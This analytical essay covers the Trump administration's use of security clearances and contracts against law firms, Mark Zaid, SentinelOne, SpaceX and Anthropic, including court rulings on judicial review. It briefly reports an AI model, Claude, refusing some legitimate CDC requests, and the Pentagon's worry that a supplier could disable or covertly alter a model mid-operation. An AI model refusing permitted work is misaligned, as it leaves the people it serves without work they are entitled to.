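That precedent concerns Jason Lee, an American of Chinese ancestry whom the FBI hired in 2003. Judge Gregory Katsas writes in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024) that Lee failed polygraph exams in 2013 and 2014 and that the FBI revoked his clearance. Lee appealed to a Justice Department committee, which ordered a third exam in 2018. Before it began, he admitted that he had been a source for press articles criticizing the FBI's polygraph practices. He refused to answer further questions about what he had told reporters, and the exam ended. The committee upheld the revocation, and the FBI fired him because his job required a clearance.

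Lee claimed that officials had discriminated against him by race and national origin and retaliated against him for his speech. The D.C. Circuit held that no court could hear any of these claims. Its reasoning on the constitutional claims had four steps:

1. Under *Egan*, controlling access to national secrets is one of the president's core constitutional powers.
2. The political question doctrine keeps courts out of matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. Judges look mainly at whether the Constitution gives the matter to another branch and whether they have workable legal standards for deciding it.
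3. Both considerations pointed against review. The Constitution gives the decision to the president, and a clearance depends on judgments about loyalty, character and discretion that no legal test can settle.
4. Constitutional claims about the reasons for a revocation are therefore off limits, at least where Congress has not restricted the president.

Under the last step, Congress could still allow courts to hear such claims. The existing statute on clearance procedures seems unlikely to be enough for Zaid, because it entitles executive branch employees to reasons and a chance to reply, and he is a private lawyer.

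Katsas called the question "difficult", mostly because of *Webster v. Doe*, which Howell had cited. In that case, the CIA had dismissed a gay employee under a statute that gave its director broad discretion to fire people. The Supreme Court held that the employee could still bring constitutional claims, and warned that denying him any court to hear them would raise a "serious constitutional question".

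The plaintiffs read *Webster* as supporting a presumption that some court will hear a serious constitutional claim, even one about an intelligence agency. Katsas read it more narrowly, writing that the case was about a power to fire people that Congress had given to the CIA's director, not the president's own power to protect secrets. In their *Brief for Appellants* (2026), Woodward and Kambli, the Justice Department lawyers defending the law firm orders, do not cite *Webster*. They don't need to, because *Lee* already deals with *Webster* and binds the three judges hearing the appeal. Those judges can find that *Lee* does not cover these cases, but only the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court can overrule *Lee*.

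### The fight over *Greenberg*

The plaintiffs rely most on *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), the case about drug and mental health questions that had helped change Leon's mind. Judge A. Raymond Randolph wrote that a court may examine the means the government uses even if the end is entirely for the president to decide. He gave the example of officials who conduct random searches without warrants to gather information about employees who want clearances, and said nobody would think courts had to ignore the searches because clearances were involved.

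Under this reasoning, Ali could not review whether Zaid was trustworthy, but he could review whether the Constitution allowed officials to revoke the clearance without considering that. He also cited *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), in which the D.C. Circuit wrote that *Egan*'s bar on judicial review covers decisions by trained security staff. The court let an FBI employee sue over a report that had prompted a security investigation, provided he could show that a colleague had knowingly given false information.

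Woodward and Kambli read both cases as narrow exceptions. The employees in *Greenberg* all had active clearances and wanted the government to stop asking certain questions. The plaintiff in *Rattigan* complained about people outside the clearance process. Zaid and the law firms want courts to undo clearance decisions, and the president, who made those decisions, has more authority over classified information than any trained examiner.

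These are fair distinctions, but the government also quotes *Greenberg* misleadingly. Woodward and Kambli write that the court "reaffirmed" that the president has "unlimited and judicially unreviewable constitutional power" to decide who sees secrets. In the original, that sentence begins with "Suppose". Randolph was assuming such a power for the sake of argument, to show that courts could still review how the president used it.

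### Does the line hold?

The plaintiffs argue that courts may not second-guess an official's prediction about one person, but may review a revocation made without one. The two most important features of the cases support opposite conclusions.

| Case | Had officials assessed the person? | What the plaintiffs wanted | Could courts review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greenberg* | Not yet | Certain questions dropped from future vetting | Yes, but the employees lost on the merits |
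| *Lee* | Yes | His job back, back pay and damages | No |
| The four law firms | No | Clearances restored | Yes, according to the district judges |
| Zaid | No | Clearance restored | Yes, according to Ali |

Zaid's and the firms' cases are closer to *Greenberg* if what matters is whether anyone assessed the person, but closer to *Lee* if what matters is what the plaintiffs want a court to do.

The line is most convincing for claims about procedure. A judge can tell whether officials gave someone reasons and a chance to reply without deciding whether that person can keep a secret. The government accepted much of this in its Supreme Court brief in *Egan*, which Ali quotes. It agreed that the personnel board could check whether an agency had followed its clearance procedures, and could find a decision invalid if the employee had not received the protections in the agency's rules.

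Zaid's retaliation claim is harder to reconcile with *Lee*, because Lee also alleged retaliation for his speech and the court refused to hear that claim. Ali explains in a footnote that Lee was attacking the substance of the decision, but Zaid, like Lee, is challenging the reason for his revocation. The better distinction is that a judge has no security judgment to weigh in Zaid's case, because nobody offered a reason comparable to Lee's polygraph results. To decide Lee's claim, a judge would have had to ask whether the FBI would have revoked the clearance of someone with those results even without a retaliatory motive. This distinction addresses the lack of workable standards in *Lee*, but it doesn't fully answer the other half of Katsas's reasoning, that the Constitution gives this decision to the president.

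The government's best argument against this distinction concerns the remedies the judges chose. If the law firms' complaint was a lack of individual review, the judges could have ordered individual reviews. Instead they restored the clearances, and in three cases they also told agencies to stop any review under the executive orders. Woodward and Kambli argue that the cases "cannot possibly be about the process" when the judges stopped the process as well.

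This argument is weaker against Zaid. Ali set aside a decision that officials had reached improperly and let them start again, a common remedy for a procedural mistake. The firms can answer that Trump ordered the reviews themselves as punishment, so letting them continue would have prolonged the injury. But that answer depends on Trump's motive, the issue on which *Lee* is strongest.

The government also warns that people can describe almost any complaint about a decision as a complaint about how officials made it. Other appeals courts have shared this worry. In *Becerra v. Dalton* (1996), the Fourth Circuit refused to separate the Navy's decision to investigate someone from its later decision on his clearance. In *El-Ganayni v. Department of Energy* (2010), the Third Circuit accepted that courts may hear constitutional claims arising from the revocation process, but held that the plaintiff's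 claims failed because deciding them would mean examining the merits of the revocation. Both sides in the Washington appeal cite *El-Ganayni*, which suggests that a right to review might provide little protection once the government offers any security reason.

The distinction holds in these cases mainly because officials put no assessment of each person on file. It therefore gives a president a reason to have such assessments written. If a security officer had written even a page on each person's foreign contacts or handling of documents, the cases would look much more like *Lee*. The district judges did not have to decide how serious an assessment must be to count, and a court that tried to set a minimum would soon be judging the quality of security decisions.

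### The government drops its appeal and picks it up again

The government appealed the four law firm rulings between June and August 2025. On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department asked the D.C. Circuit to dismiss those appeals, which would have left all four injunctions in place. The next day it asked to withdraw that request. The court agreed, as the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports, and the government filed its brief on March 6.

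The court had already granted the government a faster schedule in Zaid's case, over his objection (Petrillo, Vandergriff and Moore, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, 2025). In February the government argued that Ali had intruded on the president's authority over classified information (*Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*, Washington Examiner, 2026). It didn't try to drop that appeal, and the contrast with the law firm appeals suggests that the Justice Department may have cared more about its power over clearances than about the firms. Its brief doesn't explain the reversal, so this is only a guess.

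### How the government defends the rest of the orders

Woodward and Kambli defend the law firm orders section by section, which makes sense because their case is much stronger on some sections than on others.

On Sections 3 and 5, which cover contracts and buildings, the brief argues that the firms sued too early, because agencies had not yet carried out these sections and might have done so lawfully. For example, an agency might have ended a contract only after finding that a firm had discriminated. The brief also relies on the instruction that agencies follow "applicable law". But agencies had already sent contractors disclosure requests, which Judge Howell ordered them to withdraw, and officials had turned Perkins Coie's lawyers away from meetings. Agencies did not get further because the judges stopped them within days.

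On retaliation, the government says Trump was acting mainly against conduct the First Amendment does not protect: discrimination, misconduct in court and what some of the firms' lawyers had done as prosecutors. It argues that even if he was wrong about the discrimination, he was not punishing speech. It also argues that any other motive is irrelevant if he would have issued the orders for those reasons alone. The brief supports that last point by citing *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban.

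The government's appeal brief does not cite *Umbehr*, the trash hauler's case, which the government had relied on in the district courts to argue that it deserved deference as a customer. The government also does not address *Vullo* on the pressure the orders put on clients, although Judge Bates had held that under *Vullo* even proof of real discrimination would not have justified Section 3. The brief cites *Vullo* only once, in a passage about the government's right to speak.

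**The discrimination inquiry (Section 4).** The government has a better case here. It says the EEOC's letters to law firms were voluntary requests for information, sent before any formal charge, and that most firms never replied. That partly answers Howell's objection that the agency may investigate only after someone files a sworn charge. The government also repeats its argument that the inquiry would have gone ahead without the order.

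**Trump's accusations (Section 1).** The government argues that a president may say what he likes about a law firm, and quotes Bates, who agreed. It adds that the other three injunctions, read literally, could stop a cabinet secretary from passing over a lawyer from one of these firms for a senior policy job. The court could fix this by narrowing the injunctions without reviving any of the penalties.

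The brief ends with a fallback request that the court let the remaining sections take effect if it finds some unlawful. The request is only one paragraph long, but it matters because it would allow the judges to side with the firms on contracts and with the president on clearances.

### The argument on May 14

Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan and Judges Cornelia Pillard and Neomi Rao heard both appeals on May 14, 2026. President Obama appointed Srinivasan and Pillard, and Trump appointed Rao. Paul Clement, solicitor general under George W. Bush, was to argue for the four firms and Abbe Lowell for Zaid, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

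The plaintiffs had support from the right as well as the left. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, filed a brief for the law firms, as its lawyer Morgan (2026) explains. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (Follansbee, Spitzer and Michelman, 2026) supported Zaid on behalf of several groups, including the conservative-leaning Rutherford Institute.

The government's lawyer told the judges that a president could revoke a clearance because of the holder's race or religion, or because the holder had refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, reported the exchange.

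The government's answer on race had some support in precedent, because the D.C. Circuit had refused to hear Lee's claim of racial discrimination. The bribe is a more useful test because revoking a clearance over an unpaid bribe involves no judgment about anyone's loyalty. If courts can review that revocation, they can sometimes examine the motive for a revocation, and the government would have to explain why retaliation against a lawyer's clients is different. The government avoided that problem by allowing no exceptions.

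Congress could still impeach a president who sold clearances. But impeachment would not give a clearance, or the job that depended on it, to someone who had refused to pay.

### What each outcome would leave of the clearance lever

The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) listed Zaid's case in June as argued and awaiting decision, and no ruling in either appeal appears to have followed by early December. The injunctions remain in force in the meantime. The judges could decide the clearance question in several ways:

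| Possible ruling | The four firms | Zaid | What a president could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts can review revocations made without an individual assessment | Keep their clearances | Keeps his clearance | Revoke clearances one at a time, with a file on each person |
| Courts can review only the procedure | Agencies may have to review each person | Agencies may have to give him reasons and a hearing | The same, with clearances possibly suspended during the review |
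| Courts can review a policy toward a group, but not a decision about a named person | Keep their clearances | Loses his injunction | Revoke the clearances of people he names |
| Courts cannot review any of it | Lose protection for their clearances | Loses his injunction | Suspend or revoke any clearance, for any reason |

The first outcome would be a limited defeat for the government. A president could no longer suspend the clearances of everyone at a firm overnight, and slower individual decisions would give the firm time to reassign work. Officials would also have to give reasons under their own names, which they might later have to defend to Congress or an inspector general. But a determined administration could still take clearances away from most of the people it wanted to.

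The second would follow from taking the government's argument about remedies seriously. Courts already issue such orders in related cases. In July 2026, a divided Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. That case concerned dismissals over diversity-related assignments, not clearances. Such an order would help Zaid much less than his injunction if he had to wait for the hearing without a clearance.

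The third would expose a weakness in the firms' favorite argument. Howell had stressed that the Perkins Coie order was a general policy, but Trump named Zaid individually. A court that relied on her distinction alone would protect 24 people at a large firm but not a lawyer targeted on his own. It would also give a president a reason to list the lawyers individually next time. Ali avoided this problem by asking whether anyone had made an assessment, which is a better test because it does not depend on how many people the president punishes at once.

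In the fourth scenario, the firms could still keep their injunctions against the sections on contracts and building access, since *Egan* and *Lee* don't address either. That would preserve most of the business of a firm like Perkins Coie, where about 1 percent of staff hold clearances. Zaid has no such protection, and neither does a company whose main work is classified.

The loser can ask the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court to take the case. Appeals courts describe *Egan*'s limit in different ways, which may make the Supreme Court more likely to take it. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out a former Homeland Security employee's suit over a stalled clearance but called the limit "nonjurisdictional". Courts have to enforce a jurisdictional limit even if nobody raises it, but the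 government can usually give up a nonjurisdictional one by failing to argue it. The distinction would not have helped Zaid, because the government has argued the point from the start.

A broad ruling for the government could also affect security decisions other than clearances. The D.C. Circuit has already extended *Egan* once, in *Foote v. Moniz* (2014), to an Energy Department program that certifies people to work around nuclear materials. Each further extension would let officials cut off more work without giving a judge their reasons.

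## SentinelOne and SpaceX: two technology companies under pressure in 2025

Trump also used clearances and contracts against technology companies. On April 9, 2025, the day he signed the Susman Godfrey order, he told agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. An official he had fired in 2020 was an executive there, and left within a week. Two months later Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies. The largest belonged to SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, which kept most of its contracts.

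Perhaps this kind of pressure works when a firm needs the government more than the government needs the firm. That explains SpaceX's case fairly well, but SentinelOne's less easily.

### The Krebs memorandum

Chris Krebs was the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber defense agency. Trump fired him in November 2020, after CISA called that year's election the "most secure in American history". By 2025 Krebs was SentinelOne's chief intelligence and public policy officer.

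In the White House memorandum *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump accuses Krebs of suppressing conservative views and of "falsely and baselessly" denying that the 2020 election was rigged. He told agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held and to investigate both his conduct in office and six years of CISA's work. Agencies also had to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", pending a review of whether those clearances were "consistent with the national interest". It is unclear whether Krebs himself had a clearance to revoke. Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* reports that he did not answer when asked.

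Trump did not accuse SentinelOne of anything. He came closest to giving a reason when he said that people who "engage in or support such conduct" should lose access to the nation's secrets. But SentinelOne employed Krebs after he left the government, which is not the same as supporting what he did at CISA.

The memorandum was narrower than the law firm orders. Trump did not cut off SentinelOne's contracts, bar its staff from federal buildings or make its customers disclose their business with it. But the phrase "entities associated with Krebs" was broad, and Trump named only SentinelOne. Any company that had taken Krebs's advice had some reason to worry that it would be targeted too.

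### What it cost SentinelOne

Fewer than 10 SentinelOne employees had clearances, according to the company's *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025). The company had more than 2,700 staff at the end of April 2025, so the suspensions affected less than 0.4 percent of them, compared with about 1 percent at Perkins Coie. SentinelOne called the White House a "crucial collaborator", promised to cooperate with any review and said it did not expect a material effect on its business.

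But SentinelOne's shares fell 7 percent the next day, according to Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025). Other cybersecurity shares fell too, though by less, so the memorandum probably explains only part of the drop.

SentinelOne's next quarterly report, *S Q1 FY26 Form 10 Q*, offers some support for the company's calm. Sales to governments had never been a significant part of its revenue, and total revenue for the quarter was $229 million, up 23 percent from a year earlier. But lost sales would hardly have shown up yet, because the quarter ended only three weeks after Trump signed the memorandum and the company spreads the revenue from each subscription over one to three years.

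A change in the report's warnings to investors is more informative. In its previous annual report, SentinelOne warned that an agency might refuse to grant it a clearance, which could hurt its reputation and worry other agencies. After the memorandum, it added that the government might suspend or revoke clearances, including by "executive order", and that it could lose "sales and business opportunities" as a result. The new wording shows that SentinelOne thought a suspension could lose it more than the work of the few people who held clearances. It does not prove that any customer left, because companies write these warnings cautiously.

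SentinelOne does not appear to have sued. It had little to gain, and the law on clearances looked discouraging at the time. Judge Leon had just refused to restore WilmerHale's clearances, and the law firms' early victories concerned contracts and building access, which the Krebs memorandum did not address. The government could also have argued that the First Amendment gives little protection to what Krebs said as part of his government job. SentinelOne would then have had to rely on its own right to associate with him.

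Neither SentinelOne nor the White House seems to have announced the result of the review, so the suspension may still be in force. The only link Trump stated between the company and the accusations was its association with Krebs, who later resigned from the company. SentinelOne repeated its warning about the suspended clearances in its Form 10-Q for the quarter to April 30, 2026. By then it had more than 3,000 staff and still held the authorization that cloud companies need to sell to federal agencies.

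### Krebs resigns and the industry stays quiet

Krebs resigned on April 16, a week after the memorandum. He wrote in an email to staff, "This is my fight, not the company's" (Satter, 2025, *Ex-CISA chief Chris Krebs leaving SentinelOne following Trump pressure*). Nextgov's *Former cyber official Chris Krebs to leave SentinelOne in bid to fight* (2025) reports that he said the decision was solely his and that he had offered his resignation to the chief executive, Tomer Weingarten. Weingarten told staff that Krebs had the company's "full respect".

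Uren (2025), in *Trump vs. Krebs and the Sound of Silence*, writes instead that the memorandum forced Krebs out. Both accounts could be true. SentinelOne may never have asked him to leave, but while he stayed, his colleagues were at risk over a dispute that didn't involve them.

Reuters contacted 33 of the largest US cybersecurity companies and three industry groups, and only one, the Cyber Threat Alliance, commented on Trump's action. Its president, Michael Daniel, said that targeting a company because the president dislikes someone who works there is itself a weaponization of government. Microsoft, where Krebs once worked, declined to comment. Rubrik, where he had served on an advisory board, said only that the board had been inactive since 2023.

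Companies often refuse to discuss a competitor's troubles, so their silence alone is weak evidence of fear. But two people in the industry attributed it to fear. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security, said of a broader response that "the risk is just too high". An executive who would not be named asked what the government would do to someone like himself if it was willing to crush Krebs.

Krebs disagreed with this approach, which he called "lay-low-and-hope-this-blows-over". He also compared his case with those of the law firms, telling the Wall Street Journal that the government was "pulling its levers to punish dissent", according to The Hill's *Former top CISA official leaving SentinelOne to challenge Trump administration probe*. Four law firms sued, but no cybersecurity company seems to have done the same, perhaps because so little was at stake for SentinelOne.

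### The threat to SpaceX

Musk had been a senior adviser to Trump and run his cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency. After leaving, he attacked Trump's tax and spending bill. On June 5, Trump posted that canceling Musk's government contracts would be the easiest way to save federal money, according to Tesla North's *Trump Wanted to Cut SpaceX Contracts, But Most Were Too ‘Vital’* (2025). The next day, Trump told reporters, "We'll take a look at everything."

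Musk threatened in turn to retire SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft, then withdrew the threat. Dragon was the only American vehicle that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station. SpaceX was also building a network of hundreds of spy satellites under a classified contract.

The White House then ordered the Pentagon and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion, four people familiar with the order told Reuters. On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, asked departments for "scorecards" listing each contract's value and whether another company could do the work. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the review as a search for waste. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said it was "for political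 ammunition".

Both accounts rely mainly on anonymous sources. The timing favors the second, because the request went out four days after Trump's post. The question about competitors would have been useful under either account, since officials needed the answer to know which contracts they could cancel.

Officials found they could not cancel most of SpaceX's contracts because the Pentagon and NASA relied too heavily on the work, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025). Some contracts remained under scrutiny in July, but there seem to be no reports that the government canceled any because of the dispute.

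Trump's officials had more freedom over future work, because giving a new contract to another company is much easier than replacing a spacecraft that already carries the government's astronauts. SpaceX had been the frontrunner for a large part in Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense system, but after the quarrel the administration began looking for other suppliers, according to Futurism, citing Reuters. The Pentagon gave SpaceX a $5.9 billion award in April, before the two men fell out, although the summary of the Journal's report cites it as a sign that SpaceX kept winning work despite the tensions.

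SpaceX needed the government too. Federal agencies provided about $3.9 billion of its revenue in 2025, or 20.9 percent, down from 25.2 percent in 2023, according to share offering figures cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The company warned investors that the government could end its contracts "at its convenience and without advance notice".

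Trump and Musk reconciled in September 2025, and in October 2026 the Pentagon gave Musk a role in deciding which weapons to build, according to *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build* (Tiarsmith, 2026). SpaceX is nonetheless becoming less dependent on government revenue. Musk expects the government's share to fall below 10 percent, even though agencies are paying the company more than they did a year earlier, according to *Musk erwartet weniger als 10 % Staatsumsatz bei SpaceX* (Dobler, 2026).

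### Who needed whom more?

| | SentinelOne | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| What Trump did | Suspended clearances | Threatened to cancel contracts |
| How much the firm needed the government | Little: fewer than 10 cleared staff, and government sales were not significant | A lot: about a fifth of revenue |
| How much the government needed the firm | Probably little: rivals sell similar products | A lot: no other American way to fly astronauts to the space station |
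| Did the government carry it out? | Yes, as far as is known | No, for most contracts |
| What the other side did | Krebs resigned within a week | Musk withdrew his threat and softened some of his criticism |

SpaceX needed the government more than SentinelOne did, yet it lost less. If a firm's own dependence mattered most, SpaceX should have lost more. The government's need for SpaceX protected it, so the two cases support only the half of the idea that concerns how much the government depends on a firm.

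The idea also leaves out what it costs a firm to give in. A firm has reason to give in when

*chance that the government acts × loss if it does > cost of giving in*

Officials are less likely to carry out a threat that would hurt their own agencies, so the government's need for the firm mostly affects the first term. The firm's need for the government affects the second.

SentinelOne's known losses were small, but ending the dispute meant losing only one executive, who offered to leave. The company also had to consider what Trump might do next, and he had just shown in the law firm orders how he could target a company's customers.

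SpaceX had far more to lose. Even a 5 percent chance of losing a year's federal revenue would have meant an expected loss of about $195 million, so Musk had a reason to make peace even if he thought Trump was bluffing. He began to back down within days, before officials had finished their review. So the threat may have had some effect even though the government could not carry out most of it.

Several other explanations fit the facts at least as well. The most obvious is that Trump and Musk reconciled in September. That may explain why no further action followed, but it can't explain the review's findings, which newspapers had already reported in July.

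The law may also have protected SpaceX. Trump had publicly threatened an existing contractor right after its owner criticized him, which is close to what happened to the Kansas trash hauler in *Umbehr*. The threat would have been strong evidence of retaliation. Reuters reported that it was unclear whether the government could legally cancel the contracts, although none of the published accounts gives legal risk as the reason it kept them.

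The small number of clearances at SentinelOne may explain nearly all of its decision not to sue. The suspension affected fewer than 10 people, so the company could put up with it, and a lawsuit would have drawn attention to a dispute it wanted customers to forget. On this view, the suspension had little direct effect on the company, and Krebs left because he wanted to fight Trump without involving his employer.

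It is also hard to say whether the pressure on SentinelOne changed the company's behavior in the way Trump wanted, because he never asked it for anything. If he wanted to punish Krebs, he succeeded. Paul Weiss got the order against it withdrawn by making promises, but SentinelOne doesn't seem to have received any public reprieve, even after Krebs left.

Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially when they differ in the lever, the size of the company and the man Trump was angry with. The government loses very little by suspending a few clearances, but canceling a launch contract could leave it without a way to reach orbit. A better test would be a case in which the government punishes a company it relies on, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it excluded Anthropic while still depending on its Claude models.

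## Anthropic: the 2026 blacklisting and the San Francisco rulings

The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models for more than a year when it formally declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026. The two sides had disagreed about whether Anthropic could forbid the military to use Claude for two purposes. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. The company sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favor twice. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out most of the facts.

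### The agreement and the two limits

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data software company. In March 2025 the Pentagon moved to Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security users. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that handles clearances, vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

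Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to stop prohibited uses.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two.

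Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. In surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also argued that a promise to stay within the law would not be enough, because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

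On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the Pentagon's position a general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Any company with its own limits on use would have to give them up to keep selling to the military.

By then the argument was becoming public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

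### From the deadline to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense.

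Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms.

Trump responded on Truth Social the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company on X of "arrogance and betrayal". In what he called a final decision, he told his department to designate it a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

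The paperwork came after Friday, February 27. On Monday, March 2, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and its main negotiator with Anthropic, completed a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday, March 3. Anthropic received the designation on Wednesday, March 4. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

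The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Lin dates this order to March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's account, dates it to March 6.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth objected mainly to a private company having a say in how the military fights. He wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over operational decisions, which belong to the president and his commanders. This argument is somewhat persuasive even if one supports Anthropic's two limits, because terms such as "mass surveillance" need interpreting, and the Pentagon did not want to argue with a supplier about their meaning during a war.

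Michael's memo went further and explained why he thought Anthropic had become dangerous. He wrote that the risk had grown in stages during the negotiations:

- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.
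- It used the talks for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- During active military operations, an Anthropic executive questioned how the military was using Claude, in a comment to one of the Pentagon's software vendors.

He also argued that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, so a hostile supplier could switch Claude off during an operation, change its behavior or hide flaws in a new version. In court, the government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

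The complaint about the phone call is the most serious, because an officer who has to ask a company for permission in an emergency may lose time. But Anthropic was offering a way around its limits, not asking to approve operations in general. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before the Pentagon took any action, that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had questioned. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The CDC incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work without anyone meaning harm, which is a good reason to choose suppliers carefully but not evidence of sabotage.

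### Not buying, excluding and boycotting

Everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and buy from someone else. The dispute was over the government's further steps, so Lin did not have to decide who was right about military AI. She separates those steps in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

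| Measure | Example of what it would stop | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying Claude | The Pentagon's own use of Claude | A buyer's ordinary choice, which nobody disputed |
| The Pentagon excludes Anthropic from national security systems | A contractor supplying an intelligence system with Claude built in | Section 3252, if the Pentagon meets its conditions |
| Every agency bans Claude | The National Endowment for the Arts using Claude to design its website | Trump cited none |
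| Military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic | A contractor running its customer service chatbot on Claude | None, as the government conceded |

The contractor ban was harsher than anything in the law firm orders, which made contractors disclose their dealings with a firm but did not forbid those dealings. At a hearing on March 24, the government's lawyer told Lin that Hegseth's announcement of the ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Asked why Hegseth had made it, he answered, "I don't know." He said the Pentagon would not drop a contractor for unrelated business with Anthropic, and that a contractor could even use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. But the government would not agree to a court order against the ban.

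Amodei (2026) had already told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to Claude used directly in Pentagon contracts. By then, major law firms were warning government contractors to check where they used Anthropic's products and prepare alternatives. Even if a company's lawyers think the defense secretary has probably exceeded his powers, they are unlikely to advise the company to ignore him.

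### What Section 3252 requires

Section 3252 is the Pentagon's own statute for excluding suppliers on supply chain grounds. Congress passed the original version in a defense bill for 2011 because it worried that foreign-made components could carry counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks. The statute covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise tamper with it to spy on it or disrupt it. These systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". According to Lin, the government had never applied the label to an American company before.

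A supplier facing exclusion under Section 3252 does not get the notice and hearing that come with debarment. Congress put other safeguards in their place, and the defense secretary has to complete them before acting:

1. He consults procurement and other relevant officials. Under the Pentagon's own rules, they must have a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.
2. He finds in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".
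3. He notifies committees of Congress, and tells them which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

Section 3252 also lets the secretary exclude a supplier only from the Pentagon's national security systems. He cannot use it to keep the supplier out of other agencies or to make contractors drop the supplier altogether.

### The March injunction

Anthropic sued on March 9, asking the court to remove the designation and make agencies withdraw the related directives (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). It filed a second case in Washington the same day. The Pentagon had also invoked Section 4713, and challenges under that statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit (Lawfare).

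Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. She found that Anthropic would probably prove "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", a denial of due process and violations of Section 3252. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

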